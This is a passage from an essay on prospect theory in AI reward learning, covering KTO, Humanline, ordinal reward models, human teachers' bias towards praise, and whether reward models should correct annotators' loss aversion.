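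The proof has two implications for loss aversion. R4 does not copy the uneven spacing of a person's scale into the reward. But when the items are single responses, any curve that preserves their order fits the categories equally well, whether λ is 1, 2 or 10. In that case, the network and its training, rather than the ratings, determine the distances between rewards that matter in policy training.

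Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 on people. A review they cite found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed for learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. Eight participants each rated 100 clips of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both. They chose how many categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a category, and many gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the task. In both tasks, robots trained with R4 learned faster and ended with higher scores than those trained with the older method.

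This variety makes it hard to estimate a loss-aversion coefficient from the ratings. A participant with 12 categories and one with 4 have no common midpoint, and nothing shows which of their categories count as losses. Rare categories also have a large influence in R4. If a participant puts one clip in the lowest category and 40 in the middle one, training uses the lowest clip 40 times as often as each middle clip. A reward learned this way could be especially sensitive to a few very bad examples, regardless of how the participant felt about losses.

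A language-model version of the idea gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to every score on an ordered scale. The chance that A is preferred to B is the chance that A's score is higher:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over s of P(A scores s) × P(B scores less than s)

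Suppose there are three scores, with probabilities, from lowest to highest, of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for B. The chance that A scores higher is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.57. The chance that B scores higher is 0.13, and the chance of a tie is 0.30. The formula uses only the order of the scores. If annotators disagree because they have different standards, as Farid and Grace did, the model can represent this as a distribution with two peaks. But policy training needs one number per response, and averaging the scores again assumes that the steps between them are equal.

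The same paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", and trains the model to keep each response's scores in the matching part of the scale. The labels provide a fixed point from which to measure gains and losses, which comparisons lack. They raised the average score on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, but those benchmarks, like the others, mostly measure whether the model orders responses correctly. "Normal" could serve as a reference point in a model of loss aversion, provided that annotators use it to mean what they expect rather than what they consider average.

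### More praise than blame

Most real feedback is positive. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports average ratings of 2.87 for helpfulness, 2.96 for correctness and 3.64 for coherence, on a scale from 0 to 4. As with the language-model judges' near-perfect scores, ratings can fall further below these averages than they can rise above them, and this asymmetry can look like loss aversion.

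The annotators gave the same responses an average of 1.70 for complexity and 2.00 for verbosity, where a high number isn't praise, so they did not simply favour high numbers. Either the responses were mostly good, which is plausible for the models that wrote them, or the annotators were generous only when judging quality.

Written comments have a similar skew. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 responses into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the information was accurate. Excluding partial answers, 64.6 per cent of the judgments were "yes". They chose this format over a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4.

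The best evidence that people lean towards praise for reasons other than the quality of the behaviour comes from experiments in which they teach a simulated robot or animal. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging a mouse, and on average 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the right things.

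Some participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Neither explanation involves a value function. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that later work by Knox and Stone confirmed the bias.

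In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) showed that the bias can mislead a learner even when people understand the scale as symmetric. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. The feedback options, from worst to best, were a mild shock, scolding, nothing, praise and treats, and the instructions said that equal distances from the middle were equally good or bad. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would let a dog earn a net reward by walking up the path, turning back through the garden and starting again. The net reward averaged 1.20 over six steps, where the maximum for a single step was 1.

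Participants understood what the dog would like. When Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 92 per cent said yes. They seem to have meant their feedback as a comment on whether each step was correct, rather than as a reward for the dog to accumulate. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, the loop still yielded a reward of 0.67 on average, although praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved.

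The dog experiment also shows how prospect theory could be wrongly credited with an improvement. If each praise is worth 0.5 and each scolding −0.5, a loop with four praises and two scoldings totals 1.0. If a developer multiplied the scoldings by 2.25, the loop would total −0.25 and a reward-maximising dog would stop walking it. The dog would learn better, but the developer would have corrected for people's style of teaching, not their loss aversion. The correction would fail for the 17 participants who tended to praise any step on the path, including steps away from the house, because a dog could walk back and forth without ever being scolded.

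*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a similar problem with TAMER, a method that learns from a person's approval and disapproval. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, TAMER's score in a small navigation game never rose above −18. The result is suggestive at best because there were only three trials.

None of this contradicts loss aversion, which concerns the strength of negative reactions, not their frequency. A teacher could punish rarely and harshly. But a developer who estimated a loss-aversion coefficient from total praise and total blame would get a value below 1 for many of these teachers, and that value would mostly reflect the teachers' kindness or their beliefs about how learners learn.

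### An experiment that could settle it

The missing evidence is a study that measures ratings, comparisons and choices under risk in the same annotators, using the same texts. HelpSteer2 comes closest, because its annotators both rated and compared the responses. Their preference grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same rating, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5 per cent of cases.

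But the annotators rated the two responses one after the other. Wang and colleagues say they chose this so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. The ratings are therefore closer to joint than to separate evaluation. The standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings was 1.27, up from 0.98 in the first version of the dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*. Seeing both responses may have spread the ratings out, as it did for Kimi K2.5, though the developers also used a wider range of models.

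A better experiment would have annotators rate responses one at a time in separate sessions, and compare them later in random order. Using the same responses, it would then offer them a choice between a decent response for certain and a gamble that gives an excellent one with probability p and a poor one otherwise. Annotators would have to use the response they received, for instance to complete a paid task, so that the losses were real. The experimenter would vary p to find the value at which each annotator is indifferent between the two options.

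Gambles alone would not be enough. Suppose annotators are indifferent at a p of 67 per cent. They may have a λ of 2, or the poor response may simply be twice as far from the decent one as the excellent response is. To separate the two, the experimenter can again move the reference point with examples, this time poor, decent or excellent ones for three groups. If people weigh the probabilities correctly and the value function has no curvature, the two explanations predict different results:

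| Examples shown first | Indifference point, λ = 2 and equal steps in quality | Indifference point, no loss aversion and a larger step below "decent" |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 67% |
| Decent | 67% | 67% |
| Excellent | 50% | 67% |

As with money, loss aversion affects only mixed gambles, so the indifference point rises in the middle row and falls again in the last. Mild curvature, with the 1992 exponent of 0.88, would change the first and last figures to 54 and 46 per cent but leave the pattern recognisable. Distorted probabilities could blur the pattern further, so the experimenter would also need to measure that distortion, using gambles over money.

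The experimenter would then apply the same test to the ratings and comparisons, dividing the gap between the poor and decent responses by the gap between the decent and excellent ones in each group. If annotators use one value function for everything, this ratio should double in the middle group for all three tasks. If they behave like Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers, it should double for the gambles and stay the same for the ratings. The result for comparisons could fall anywhere between those two, depending on how much of the annotators' error comes from misjudging quality. A rating scale with unequal steps would distort the ratio in every group, so the change between groups matters more than the ratio in any one group. Annotators who have seen excellent examples might also rate more strictly without feeling any differently, but strictness can't explain a change in which gambles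 they accept.

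## Prospect theory inside the training objective

Developers can use prospect theory in training without first running such an experiment. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted the value function that Tversky and Kahneman had fitted to people's choices between gambles, and used it to train language models. Their method, KTO, uses outputs that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, and needs no reward model or comparisons between outputs. KTO trains good models, but its success may have little to do with how people value text.

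### KTO step by step

KTO gets its reward from the language model itself. Since the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), the change in that probability reveals the reward behind it, up to a constant for each prompt. KTO therefore defines the implied reward as

r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

Suppose training has made each of the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) in the polite email reply 5 per cent more likely. Each token adds 0.049 to the logarithm, so r is about 9.8. Before training, r is zero for every response.

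The next step is to choose a reference point, z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written, so z₀ should be the average implied reward of the model's own outputs, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. Sampling those outputs would be slow, so they estimate z₀ from the current training batch by pairing each prompt with the response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios. If four such pairs have log-ratios of 5, −1, 3 and 0, z₀ is 1.75. If the average is negative, they use zero.

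"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" avoids estimating the reference point from each prompt's own response, because these responses are often deliberately good or bad examples with extreme rewards. The paper accepts that its estimate is biased, but argues that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards outputs the person had recently judged.

The distance from the reference point then passes through a value function:

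v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the output is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the output is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and λ_D and λ_U are separate weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. The penalty is the weight minus v. The polite reply is about 8 above the reference point, so with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, v is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the penalty is 0.31. If an annotator had marked the same reply undesirable, the penalty would be 0.69.

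Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with a logistic curve because the power function's exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten as gains or losses grow, but the logistic curve flattens much faster. With these settings, doubling a gain from 20 to 40 raises its value by 27 per cent, compared with 84 per cent under the 1992 function.

The larger difference is that KTO applies the curve to a change in the probability that a model will produce a text, rather than to a sum of money. Annotators never see this change in probability.

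KTO can also use ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the simplest way is to label scores above a threshold desirable and scores below it undesirable, and to give extreme scores more weight. The developer then decides which ratings count as gains, regardless of the annotator's own standard.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. A HALO compares the trained model with an earlier one to get an implied reward, subtracts a reference point (the average implied reward over some set of responses), and applies a value function that never decreases. The loss is a weighted average of the resulting values, plus a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, and don't claim that a formula can be fully aware of human behaviour.

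Two widely used methods meet the definition. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its penalty for a preferred response and a rejected one is

−log σ(β × implied reward of preferred − β × implied reward of rejected)

The rejected response serves as the reference point, and the value function is log σ. Measured from the function's value at the reference point, a loss of 2 counts about 2.5 times as much as a gain of 2. The ratio falls to 1.05 when the loss and gain are 0.1, so the curve has no kink at the reference point, unlike the 1992 function.

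The other method, PPO-Clip, is the usual way to carry out the last step of RLHF. It compares each token's probability with its probability under the previous version of the model, and clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, once a good token has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit in that update, but if the token has become less likely, the objective still rewards correcting this. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that this clipped objective is also a HALO for a single update with the tokens' scores held fixed.

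The definition captures little of how people value outcomes. It requires neither loss aversion nor curvature, so a straight line qualifies as a value function. It mainly excludes penalties that don't depend on a comparison with an earlier model. These include conditional fine-tuning, which labels each training example as good or bad and later asks the model for good ones, and SLiC, which combines a required margin between two responses with ordinary imitation of good text.

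Ethayarajh and colleagues compared these two methods with two HALOs, DPO and a simplified PPO, on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The comparison included only two methods of each kind, so any of the many other differences between them could explain the result.

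### What happened to loss aversion

KTO replaces the single coefficient λ with two weights, λ_D and λ_U. The closest equivalent to λ is the ratio λ_U/λ_D. Both weights are 1 by default, so the ratio is also 1, which means no loss aversion.

Many descriptions of KTO suggest otherwise. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the two numbers "loss-aversion weights", and *SeaPO* (2025) presents KTO with a single λ for loss aversion. Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a thumbs-down should change the model more than a thumbs-up, but lists both default weights as 1.0. With those defaults, desirable and undesirable outputs at the same distance from the reference point change the model equally strongly.

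*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the loss aversion instead to "asymmetric saturation", meaning that the curve flattens sooner on one side. But the logistic curve is symmetric. The reference point creates an asymmetry because z₀ is never negative, but this works against loss aversion. Suppose z₀ is 10, and training has raised a desirable output's reward to 10 and lowered an undesirable output's to −10. The desirable output is at the reference point, where the curve is steepest, while the undesirable output is 20 below it, where the curve is 42 per cent as steep. The training signal therefore weakens sooner for the undesirable output.

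The recommended weights also favour desirable outputs. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping

λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 3/2

An earlier version of the paper put the upper limit at 4/3. With equal numbers of examples, the advice implies an equivalent λ between 0.67 and 1, whereas most estimates from gambles are above 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they say a heavier weight on undesirable outputs may work better.

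The weights mostly serve to balance the data. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the formula gives a λ_D of 10 to 15 when λ_U is 1 (10 to 13.33 under the earlier limit). With ten desirable examples for every undesirable one, λ_U would be 6.7 to 10 times λ_D. Neither figure measures how people weigh gains against losses. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the desirable examples, set λ_D to 13.33 and still trained a model that outperformed one trained with DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on KTO, describes λ_D and λ_U simply as weights on the two kinds of sample.

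Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied the weights on balanced data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The scores are percentages.

| Weights | Equivalent λ | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable outputs count twice as much | 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Undesirable outputs count 1.33 times as much | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
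| Equal | 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Desirable outputs count 1.33 times as much | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| Desirable outputs count twice as much | 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both tests. A λ of 2, close to the average estimate from gambles, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points. But the table doesn't show that favouring desirable outputs is better. A weight of 1.33 on desirable outputs, which is within the recommended range, did worse on BIG-Bench Hard than the same weight on undesirable ones. On HumanEval, a test of programming, all but one of the unequal settings scored slightly higher than equal weights. According to the paper's appendix, a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of desirable outputs worked best on imbalanced samples from three other datasets, while 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback.

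Unequal weights can do harm in either direction, partly because annotators disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and a developer marks the winner of each comparison desirable and the loser undesirable. A then has 60 desirable labels and 40 undesirable ones, and B has the reverse. With equal weights, training makes A more likely and B less likely. If undesirable labels count twice, A's 40 undesirable labels outweigh its 60 desirable ones, and training makes both replies less likely. If desirable labels count twice, training makes both more likely. This follows from the algebra that Ethayarajh and colleagues use to prove that KTO favours the majority's preference when the weights are equal. If undesirable labels were weighted by the 1992 λ of 2.25, training would at first make any reply that won less than 69 per cent of its comparisons less likely.

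KTO's weights also differ from λ in that they depend on an output's label rather than on which side of the reference point it is. A desirable output below z₀ is a loss in prospect theory's sense, but it still gets the weight λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest raising the weight in such cases but leave this for future work.

### What the ablations support

To see how much KTO's logistic curve contributes, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced it with either the concave curve log σ, as in DPO, or a straight line. The percentages below give each curve's slope at various distances from the reference point, relative to its slope at the reference point, for a desirable output and a β of 0.1.

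| Curve | 40 below | 20 below | 20 above | 40 above | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7% | 42% | 42% | 7% | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Concave | 196% | 176% | 24% | 4% | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Only the concave curve reacts more strongly to a shortfall than to a surplus, so it comes closest to the scheme that Ethayarajh and colleagues left for future work. It scored about 10 points lower than the symmetric curve on both tests. Being a HALO does not guarantee a good result, since the straight line is also a HALO and its score on BIG-Bench Hard was far below the 46.3 that the model scored before any of this training.

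The logistic curve also makes training more robust to bad labels, an advantage that doesn't depend on psychology. If a desirable example is still 40 below the reference point after much training, its label may be wrong. Such an example has almost no influence under the logistic curve, but almost the greatest possible influence under the concave curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this robustness as one explanation for KTO's success. They also point out that, for the same reason, KTO may ignore examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

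The evidence for the reference point is weaker. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered the score on GSM8K by 4.0 points and on BIG-Bench Hard by 3.6. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 4.0-point drop could be due to chance. Fixing z₀ also does not remove the reference point altogether, because the method still compares every output with the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to zero to save computation when the starting model has already learned from the same desirable examples.

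The ranking also depends on the test. On TydiQA, which has questions in several languages, standard KTO scored 31.2, below both the straight-line version (33.6) and the concave version (36.6). On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the straight-line version scored 10.3, compared with 12.5 for standard KTO and 7.8 for DPO, so its collapse on BIG-Bench Hard did not extend to open-ended writing.

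These experiments show that a bounded, symmetric curve is a useful bias to build into training, but they can't show that people have such a curve. UltraFeedback's ratings came from a language model, and GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard have correct answers, so human perception played no direct part in the labels or the scores. In one smaller experiment, human judges preferred the KTO model's response to the dataset's own answer in 72.9 per cent of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's in 62.1 per cent. This is good evidence that people liked the KTO model's responses, but they could do so whether or not its training curve matched their own value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

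### The same preferences with different values

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for modelling value directly. Their theorem is about the constant that cancelled out of Erin's comparisons. Adding it to the rewards changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, but it does change how much people value the responses, provided their reference point stays the same.

Suppose two replies have rewards of 0 and 2, the reference point is 0, and β is 1. Their values are 0.50 and 0.88, and the chance that an annotator prefers the better one is 88 per cent. Adding 4 to both rewards changes the values to 0.98 and nearly 1.00 but leaves that chance at 88 per cent, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two cases. Getting the better reply matters a great deal to the user in the first case but hardly at all in the second, where both replies are far better than the user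 expected.

The theorem depends on the condition about the reference point, because if the user's expectations also rise by 4, the distances from the reference point stay the same, and so do the values. The theorem therefore applies when people judge replies against an outside standard, such as what a good assistant would write, but not when they judge replies only against one another.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down could supply some of the missing information, because it shows whether a reply met the user's standard. In most of the KTO experiments, however, the labels came from comparisons, with every winner marked desirable and every loser undesirable. Two excellent replies compared with each other would get opposite labels, as would two terrible ones. These labels contain no information about anyone's standard, so the theorem can't explain why KTO did better than DPO on those datasets. Ethayarajh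 and colleagues suggest, however, that it may help explain KTO's larger lead with human judges.

### Humanline and distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out the other half of cumulative prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities, because Ethayarajh and colleagues reasoned that people never see the full range of a language model's possible outputs. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores the distortion and uses it to explain why some training methods work better than others.

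Offline training uses a fixed dataset of responses, while online training collects new responses from the model as it learns. Online training usually produces better models but is slower and more expensive. Liu and colleagues propose that online training works better because its data is closer to what people believe the model can produce.

People tend to overweight extreme outcomes and underweight moderate ones. In a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 60 per cent chance of winning $50, the 1992 parameters give the larger prize a weight of 26 per cent and the smaller one a weight of 35 per cent. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way, with the implied reward in place of money.

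They prove that if training data comes from a distribution close to the one people perceive, the average value calculated from it is close to the value people perceive. The proof sets an upper limit on the error but does not compare online with offline data. For that comparison, they rely on an argument about the curves' likely shapes.

They then connect the distortion to clipping. A program can imitate people's perceived probabilities by drawing tokens from the earlier model and rejecting some of them at random. It rejects a token if the ratio of its new probability to its old one is below a constant multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Every random number is equally likely unless there is distortion, which makes low numbers more likely to a degree set by γ, the parameter of the weighting curve.

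To get from random rejection to clipping, Liu and colleagues let the random number follow a much broader family of distributions and add a second threshold for tokens whose probability has risen too far. In the limit where the random numbers become constants, the program keeps only tokens whose ratio is between two fixed values. Tokens outside that range no longer affect training, as in the clipped part of PPO.

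The proof is correct about the limit, but it does little to support the psychological explanation. The limit removes γ, the only parameter that describes human distortion, and the same construction can produce any pair of clipping values. The construction would work equally well for people who perceived probabilities accurately. Clipping also applies the same range to rare and common tokens, whereas the distortion in prospect theory depends on how likely an outcome is.

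An earlier step in the derivation is also doubtful. It replaces the weight of a response with its probability p raised to the power γ. This is accurate for a rare outcome with almost nothing more extreme than it, but it can't hold for every response. If a million responses were equally likely and γ were 0.61, the 1992 estimate for gains, the weights would add up to about 219 instead of 1.

### What Humanline changes in practice

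Developers can apply the Humanline changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Every few steps, they replace the comparison model with the trained model from one step earlier, which Liu and colleagues call syncing. Developers also clip each token's probability ratio before calculating the penalty, usually to a range of 0.22 to 4.48.

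Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often a language-model judge preferred its responses to those of a stronger model on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the win rate adjusted for response length, then the unadjusted rate, both in per cent.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
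| GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |

Humanline closes almost the whole gap between offline and online training on the adjusted figures. It closes less of it on the unadjusted figures, especially for KTO, where Humanline gained 0.6 points and online training gained 5.3. Humanline made the KTO model's responses about 15 per cent shorter, and the adjustment favours shorter responses. With a 27-billion-parameter model, DPO with Humanline matched online DPO on the adjusted measure (67.5 against 66.5 per cent) but not on the unadjusted one (61.4 against 74.2). It matched online training only when the offline responses came from the better of two models.

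GRPO with Humanline trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. On mathematics problems, a small model trained with new data collected 1/64 as often reached 59.3 per cent accuracy, the same as one trained online.

Most of the improvement came from syncing. Without it, the models did as badly as with ordinary offline training, although clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues justify syncing on the grounds that people's standards change as the model improves, which is an idea about the reference point, not about distorted probabilities. The random rejection that their theory describes did no better than simple clipping. Their KTO runs gave desirable outputs a weight of 1.1 and undesirable ones a weight of 1, so they left out loss aversion even though they were deliberately trying to imitate human perception.

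Prospect theory also does not easily explain the mathematics result, because a program checked the answers and nobody had to perceive their value. Liu and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still in human language, but they acknowledge that distortions measured with money may not carry over to text. Chicago Booth, part of Ethayarajh's own university, published an article on the research, *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, which also calls prospect theory "but one possible" explanation.

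### Other explanations of clipping

Clipping was originally meant to keep training stable. An update based on a limited sample of responses is reliable only near the model that produced them, so the trained model shouldn't move too far at once. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as a noisy way to limit this movement, because it estimates the whole change in the model from one sampled token. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The ratio is 2, so PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. If another token falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the ratio is 0.83 and PPO doesn't clip it. *BandPO* (2026) addresses this by calculating each token's clipping range from its probability.

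*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports earlier evidence against this account, which showed that PPO doesn't reliably keep the model within the intended distance. On that view, PPO works because its training signal is good enough and other techniques stabilise it.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit makes a model's choices more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied. A developer may therefore have a reason to set unequal limits without assuming that people perceive probabilities unequally.

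Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, had used a similar combination of online and Humanline training. *GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report, describes clipping on both sides, but as a way to keep training stable. When a model generates responses and learns from them at the same time, some responses come from an outdated version of the model, and training on them can become unstable. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for a similar technique, which kept training stable for thousands of steps. These results suggest that such clipping is useful, but the stability explanation fits them at least as well as the psychological one.

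An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring the distortion directly. Researchers could show people many of a chatbot's responses, ask how likely it is to produce other specific responses, and compare their answers with the true probabilities. They could then train models on feedback from groups with different degrees of distortion. If Liu and colleagues are right, the best clipping limits should differ between the groups. If clipping works by keeping training stable, the best limits should depend on how outdated the training data is, regardless of who gave the feedback.

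## Whether to correct the asymmetry or respect it

Suppose annotators have a λ of 2 when they judge text. According to the fifth premise, developers should then build a fitted value function into the model of feedback. But a value function only describes how much extra weight people give to losses. People who agree on the measurement can still disagree about whether an AI system should give losses the same extra weight.

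Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The direct answer is yes, with a dose. It helps 96 of every 100 people who ask, by 1 unit each, and harms the other 4, who have kidney disease they didn't mention, by 12 units each. The average value of the direct answer is therefore 0.96 − 0.48, or 0.48 units. The cautious answer, to check with a pharmacist first, is worth 0.30 units to each person.

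Erin, the annotator with a λ of 2, knows these odds and gives the harm double weight. To her, the direct answer is worth 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so more often than not she prefers the cautious one. An annotator without loss aversion would more often prefer the direct one. The two answers tie at a λ of 1.375, which lies within the lower range of estimates from gambles (1.3 to 1.5), so even a fairly precise measurement of λ might not be enough to choose between them.

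### The case for correction

The case for correcting the asymmetry begins with the claim that loss aversion is a mistake. People expect losses to hurt more than they do, as Kermer and colleagues found with small bets. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give two general reasons why people mispredict their feelings: they underestimate how well they will adapt to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. The case then claims that a reward should reflect what people would value without the mistake, and that a formula can remove it.

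Health economists have tried such formulas. To compare treatments, they give each state of health a weight from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (perfect health) and multiply it by the years a patient spends in that state. They call the result quality-adjusted life years. One way to find the weight, called time trade-off, is to ask people how many years in perfect health would be as good as 10 years with severe pain. If someone says 6, the usual weight for severe pain is 0.6.

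The correction assumes that this person starts from the 10 years in pain. Giving up 4 of them is a loss, and better health in the other 6 is a gain. If U is the weight for severe pain and the value of time is a straight line, the two balance when

6 × (1 − U) = λ × 4 × U

U is 0.6 when λ is 1 and 0.4 when λ is 2.25. On this account, the person disliked the pain more than the usual weight implies, but was reluctant to give up years of life.

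A second method, the standard gamble, asks what risk of immediate death a person would accept for a cure. Accepting a 10 per cent risk gives the person's condition a weight of 0.9. Correcting for loss aversion with a λ of 2.25 lowers that weight to 0.8, and adding the 1992 probability weighting lowers it to 0.65.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed corrections for loss aversion and probability weighting in methods that use gambles. They recommended using the corrected values when an analyst can't hold interactive sessions to deal with the biases. As evidence, they reported that two methods that should have given the same answer disagreed before the correction and agreed after it.

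Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found the same for time trade-off and the standard gamble, using parameters they had measured instead of published averages. For a state with moderate trouble walking and slight pain, the two methods gave weights of 0.605 and 0.706 before correction, and 0.442 and 0.456 after it.

In *The Corrective Approach* (2019), the same three economists consider a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores people in this state to perfect health. With the time trade-off weights, correction lowers its cost per quality-adjusted life year from about €50,600 to €35,800, which might persuade a health service to pay for it.

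Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right. Lipman and colleagues warn that the correction may push all the weights towards the middle of the scale, where they would agree regardless of what people preferred. When they wrote, no country had adopted corrected weights in its guidelines.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, asked people directly. They measured the loss aversion of 66 students in Germany, corrected each student's weights and explained what the weights meant. The students then chose whether the corrected or the uncorrected weight was closer to their own view, and set a weight themselves with a slider. These are the averages:

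| Health state | Uncorrected | Corrected | Set by the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Worst | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

For all three states, most students preferred the uncorrected weight, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. On average, students moved the sliders in the direction of the correction, but not nearly as far. If the value of time is linear, their average settings correspond to a λ of roughly 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4. The researchers had measured a median λ of 3.8 from gambles about length of life.

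This is the best direct evidence against correction by formula, though it comes from a small group of students, some of whom had trouble understanding the task. The slider is also a rating scale, with the usual uncertainty about its steps. At the least, a λ measured in one task overcorrected the same people's answers in another.

The assumed reference point could explain the failure. If the person who chose 6 healthy years took those 6 years as the reference point instead of the 10 in pain, the 4 extra years are a gain and the pain is a loss. A λ of 2.25 then raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.77 instead of lowering it to 0.4. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, which applied the correction to members of the public, also concludes that the need for correction depends on the reference point people use.

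The asymmetry is also harder to correct in a reward model. Health economists know that the loss in each respondent's answer is the years given up, but a reward model would give Erin's direct answer a single number, in which the benefits and the harm have already cancelled. Shrinking the negative rewards would not restore the right order, because the direct answer's reward is 0 and the cautious answer's is 0.30, so neither is negative. Developers would need to know how much benefit and how much harm Erin saw in the direct answer.

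### The case for respecting it

Erin might not be making a mistake. She may think that harming one patient is worse than failing to help several, and still think so after seeing all the figures. If an AI system should follow the considered wishes of the people who train it, it should give the cautious answer in that case. A developer who corrected her judgments would be training the assistant to give advice she had thought about and rejected.

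The argument depends on what a reward should represent. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock each time, so he is indifferent between them the next morning. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

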